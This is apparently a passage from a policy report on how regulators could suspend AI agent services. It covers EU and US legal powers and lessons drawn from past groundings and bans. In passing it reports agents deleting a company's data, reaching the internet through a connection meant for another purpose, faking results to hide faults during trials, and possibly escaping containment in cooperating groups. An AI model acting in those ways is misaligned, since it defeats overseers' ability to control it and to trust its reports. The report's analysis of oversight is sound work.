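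The table's figures are also based on customers using no agents during a suspension. If 40% of the tasks moved to an equally risky rival, suspension would score –$5.6 million, which is better than no action. If they moved to agents three times as risky, it would score –$48.8 million, much worse than leaving the service alone. A suspension increases the total danger when the share of tasks that move, multiplied by the relative risk of the replacement, is greater than one. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which makes it riskier, but a less capable model may also be less able to cause a disaster. A regulator would need to estimate both effects before deciding to suspend a service.

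## Who can order a suspension, and what past suspensions achieved

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the legal power to stop an AI agent it decides is too dangerous to keep running. No American agency has a power written for this, but in June an American order on exports led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models.

### What the European Commission can order

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, then evaluate a model, then ask the developer to take measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these three powers as steps of increasing severity.

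Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model only after consulting a board of national representatives. It must also have found the developer's documents insufficient or be investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The third measure is the power to suspend. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from new customers, and recalling it as taking back or disabling what customers already have. For a model on the developer's own servers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off existing customers.

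The article calls all of these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can demand steps against a serious risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue in court that withdrawal, the harsher measure, cannot require less evidence.

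The Commission may also negotiate with a developer before it asks for anything, and can make the developer's promises legally binding. A recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product surveillance rules, which normally allow at least ten working days to respond.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission act faster in emergencies by taking interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. The provision sets no time limit on the measures.

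All of this works best against a product on sale. The Commission could not have withdrawn OpenAI's unreleased prototype after the Hugging Face attack.

So far the Commission has used only its mildest powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents after the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

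On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January, and that a Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would be one way to apply the Act despite its research exemption.

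Opening an investigation would not take a model offline, and a final decision could take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The AI Office also has fewer staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

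### What American authorities can order

American regulators can ground aircraft and order car recalls, but no federal agency can order a developer to take an agent offline simply because it harmed somebody. Officials who want to stop an agent have to use a law written for another purpose.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its control over exports of sensitive technology to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case.

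Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. A company that already checked nationality could have kept serving Americans, so a similar order might leave a dangerous agent running in the United States. Export law is poorly suited to protecting third parties from an agent because it restricts who may use the agent, not what the agent does.

Courts can stop a service too. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a judge for an injunction, and companies sometimes accept a ban to settle a case. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging shoppers as thieves. State attorneys general can also seek injunctions, as Florida's has against OpenAI. A judge will want evidence and legal argument first, so this route is slower than a regulator's order.

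The White House otherwise relies on cooperation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies have good reason to agree to such requests after what happened to Fable 5, but it is unclear what the government could do if one refused.

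Congress could create a proper power to order suspensions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Approval helps after an incident only if the regulator can revoke it.

The SAFE AI Act deals with emergencies more directly. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue halting orders almost as soon as it became law, long before most of its other measures took effect. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the bill could cover a prototype like OpenAI's. Hashim and colleagues add that the government could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development.

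Other bills set different thresholds for an emergency order. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The deletion at PocketOS would have fallen far short of that threshold. Politico reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow a model down or shut it off.

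### Stopping a hosted model, a running agent and a downloaded copy

Most commercial models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers' software sends each request there. The developer can reject requests for one model, disable customers' access keys, or redirect requests to a different model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it announced the government's order.

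Customers may have more trouble finding where they were using the model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to search sales platforms, code-management tools and autonomous agents for hidden connections, including aliases, which are general names that a supplier can point at a new model. It also warned that an outside supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Some software has a fallback rule that switches it to another model automatically. This keeps the business running, but possibly on a model nobody has tested for the job.

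An agent that loses access to its model in the middle of a task stops at whatever step it has reached. The scaffold requests the next step, gets an error and ends the loop. If the bookshop's agent had stopped after deleting the damaged data store and before building a new one, the owner would have had no working logins and no agent to finish the repair.

Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices and stops after 23. Whoever takes over must know which invoices it paid, or some suppliers will get paid twice. Well-designed payment systems give each payment a unique number and reject repeats. Emails and deletions usually have no such protection.

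Switching off the model may not stop what the agent has already started. Programs it launched on a rented server can keep copying files, and any passwords it collected still work. The operator therefore also has to find those programs and cancel the passwords.

A sensible suspension order would treat new and unfinished tasks differently. The developer could refuse new tasks at once, but give agents working on ordinary tasks a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point and tell their users what remains to be done. Agents that are attacking someone should not get this extra time. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology alongside suspension and shutdown, and mentions the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

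Suspension orders don't work for open weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator can tell websites to remove the files and forbid businesses to use them, but a copy on a private computer will keep running. When Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines to study the July attack, neither the model's developer nor any government could have switched it off remotely. Suspension orders therefore have the greatest effect on developers that kept control of their models.

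### Six earlier suspensions

No government is known to have taken an agent service offline in 2026 because an agent attacked or harmed an outsider. The closest case is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since customers ran agents, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on Fable 5. The other cases come from aviation, driverless cars and chatbots.

| Case | Trigger | Who ordered it | Length | Conditions for return | Result |
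|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Regulators worldwide; the US regulator on 13 March 2019 | 20 months in the United States | New flight-control software, changes to wiring, pilot training, checks on each aircraft | Returned in November 2020 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A data leak, and doubts about privacy and children's use | Italy's data protection authority, 30 March 2023 | About four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, an age check | Returned on 28 April 2023 |
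| Cruise driverless cars | A car dragged an injured pedestrian | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 24 October 2023 | Permanent in effect | Satisfying the DMV that the cars were safe | General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people, including children | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | One to three weeks | New limits on images, and assurances from X | Returned, with a warning that blocks could resume |
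| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A possible way around safeguards against hacking | US Commerce Department, 12 June 2026 | 19 days for Fable 5 | Agreed steps against misuse, including a new filter | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July; Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations |
| Waymo on freeways | Cars entered a construction closure | California, 11 November 2026; Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide | Still in force on 18 November | – | City rides continued |

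### Whether anyone found the cause

The grounding of the 737 MAX is the best example of a suspension that led to a repair. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. In both crashes that led to the grounding, the software relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, push the nose down only once each time they indicated too steep a climb, and leave the pilots enough control to override it.

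Boeing already had most of this fix in mind before the second crash, so the grounding could have been short. But while the aircraft were grounded, regulators found a separate weakness in the flight computer, as well as wiring that did not meet safety rules. This supports the argument that a suspension gives investigators time to find faults they were not looking for.

The first grounding did not fix Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type, and airlines began flying them again about three weeks later, after inspections. The second grounding was much shorter because a mechanic could check for the bolts.

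Faults are harder to find in an AI agent than in an aircraft. Boeing's engineers could read the aircraft's software and predict how it would respond to a bad sensor reading, but nobody can read a tendency to delete files in a model's weights. An agent that wipes databases also has no single part that a mechanic can inspect.

Cruise's engineers also found the cause of their car's failure, but this did not save the company. A human-driven car had struck a woman in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they behaved after a crash, but California did not let the company carry passengers in driverless cars again.

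The Fable 5 case is less clear. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order confused much of the AI and security community, who asked what made these models uniquely risky. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to tell what the models had failed to do in June.

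### Whether a partial measure was enough

American regulators tried a narrower measure before they grounded the 737 MAX. In November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond if the nose kept dropping. The agency estimated that the software fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came four months after the order.

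This is the strongest historical evidence against leaving a service running with narrower limits. The safeguard depended on people recognising an unusual problem within seconds and reacting correctly. Human approval of an agent's actions has a similar weakness if users stop reading the requests. But the comparison applies only to severe faults. A mistaken deletion is serious for a business, but far less serious than the deaths of 157 people.

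California stopped Waymo's cars from using freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Waymo's record gave the state some reason to be so selective. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, by Waymo's count, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A complete ban might have put many passengers into more dangerous cars. But the freeway pause was Waymo's second in 2026, so a partial suspension can end before the company has solved the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the two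 recalls had no fix yet.

It is easier to keep a car off freeways than to keep an AI agent off the internet. A car permitted only on city streets could not use a freeway without someone noticing, but OpenAI's agents got online through a connection meant for another purpose. A limit on deleting databases is closer to Waymo's case, because the company that stores the data can enforce it outside the agent.

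The Cruise suspension was also partial. It covered only driverless cars, and the DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a person behind the wheel. An agent service could similarly return to a mode in which a person approves each risky step, provided the person has time to read it.

The governments that blocked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, blocked more than the image tool that people had used to undress women and children in photographs. X, the social network that offers Grok, limited the tool to paying users and later announced that it would stop the tool from editing real people into revealing clothes. The blocks probably added pressure, but so did investigations in Britain and elsewhere. The service returned before the limits worked reliably. In February, Reuters reporters still got Grok to make sexualised images of people after telling it that those people had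 not consented.

### Whether regulators punished concealment more than the fault

Cruise probably lost more through its handling of the crash than through the crash itself. A human driver had caused the first impact and fled. The DMV said Cruise showed its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging to officials.

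The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Nobody knows how the agency would have acted on the first reason alone. The later penalties were more clearly for misreporting. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more.

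Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX because it had crashed, before prosecutors established that two of the company's pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. In 2021 the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for the deception, so the fault cost Boeing much more than hiding it did.

OpenAI's silence about the German wiki looks more like the Cruise case, because the underlying harm was modest and the delay damaged trust. That supports making concealment a separate ground for suspension. The Commission's implementing regulation has a similar but smaller provision, which lets the Commission reopen a case it closed based on "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information".

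The comparison is imperfect because the DMV could check Cruise's account against a video, and needed only the last few seconds of it. To check an account of an agent's conduct, a regulator may have to read tens of thousands of messages on the developer's own servers, including some that the agent faked.

### Where the users went

Italy's block on ChatGPT gives the best evidence of what customers do when one government suspends an AI service. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a person's location rose at the same time, so at least some people seem to have kept using ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country.

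This suggests that the disruption from a short suspension fades quickly, which strengthens the case for suspensions, but also that a national block protects people less than it appears to, which weakens it. In 2023, though, most people used ChatGPT to get text that they then copied somewhere else, whereas a hospital that has connected an agent to its records cannot change supplier in two days.

Fable 5 was offline for everyone, so users could not regain access by disguising their location, but they could switch to Opus 4.8. When Cruise stopped operating in San Francisco, passengers could call a Waymo, which had its own permit and a different driving system. Agents from rival developers may differ less than Cruise and Waymo did, since several companies' models have broken into outside systems.

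Airlines had fewer choices because they could not replace a fleet in a few weeks. They kept older aircraft in service, rented others and cancelled flights. Having few alternatives made the grounding more expensive, but it also meant few customers switched to a less safe product.

### The missing test for letting an agent return

The FAA had a standard for judging the repaired 737 MAX. Its guidance sets the acceptable chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner at about one in a billion hours of flight. Test flights can't last long enough to confirm that rate, so engineers calculate how often each part fails and add backups until the combined chance is low enough. For software, they follow strict procedures. This method can fail, as when Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault in the original design. But regulators could identify that assumption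 and make Boeing change the design.

Regulators have a rougher standard for driverless cars, whose crashes they can compare with those of human drivers on the same kind of road. Agents have no such baseline, because nobody collects figures on how often human technicians delete the wrong database. Watching an agent handle a million requests to summarise an email would also reveal little about how it behaves when it lacks a password.

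The Italian authority set conditions that it could check, such as a notice on a website and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. It had also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI said that correcting such errors was technically impossible at the time and offered to delete the information instead. The authority let the service return under conditions that improved people's rights but did not make the model's answers reliable.

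Anthropic brought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back in July with a new filter and a staged release. The government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft came back later than Anthropic's own.

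A staged return could also work after an agent has caused harm. Suppose a developer's agent made one unauthorised deletion in every 10,000 tasks, and the developer believes it has repaired the fault. If the agent normally does a million tasks a day, a trial with 1% of them covers 10,000 a day. If the repair failed, the trial would cause about one unauthorised deletion a day instead of 100. To be 95% confident that the new rate is below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without an unauthorised deletion, which takes 30 days. A trial with 10% of the tasks would take three days, but a failed repair would cause about ten unauthorised deletions a day.

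The calculation works for a fault that is fairly common and easy to recognise. It would have been little use after the Hugging Face attack, because agents that fake their results can also hide faults during a trial, and an escape by hundreds of cooperating agents may never occur in a trial with a few customers. For such faults, a regulator would have to test the containment instead, for example by having outsiders try to get an agent out and checking how quickly staff notice and stop the attempt. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's implementing regulation sets a pass mark for such a test, so the Commission would have to choose one while the developer lost money every day.
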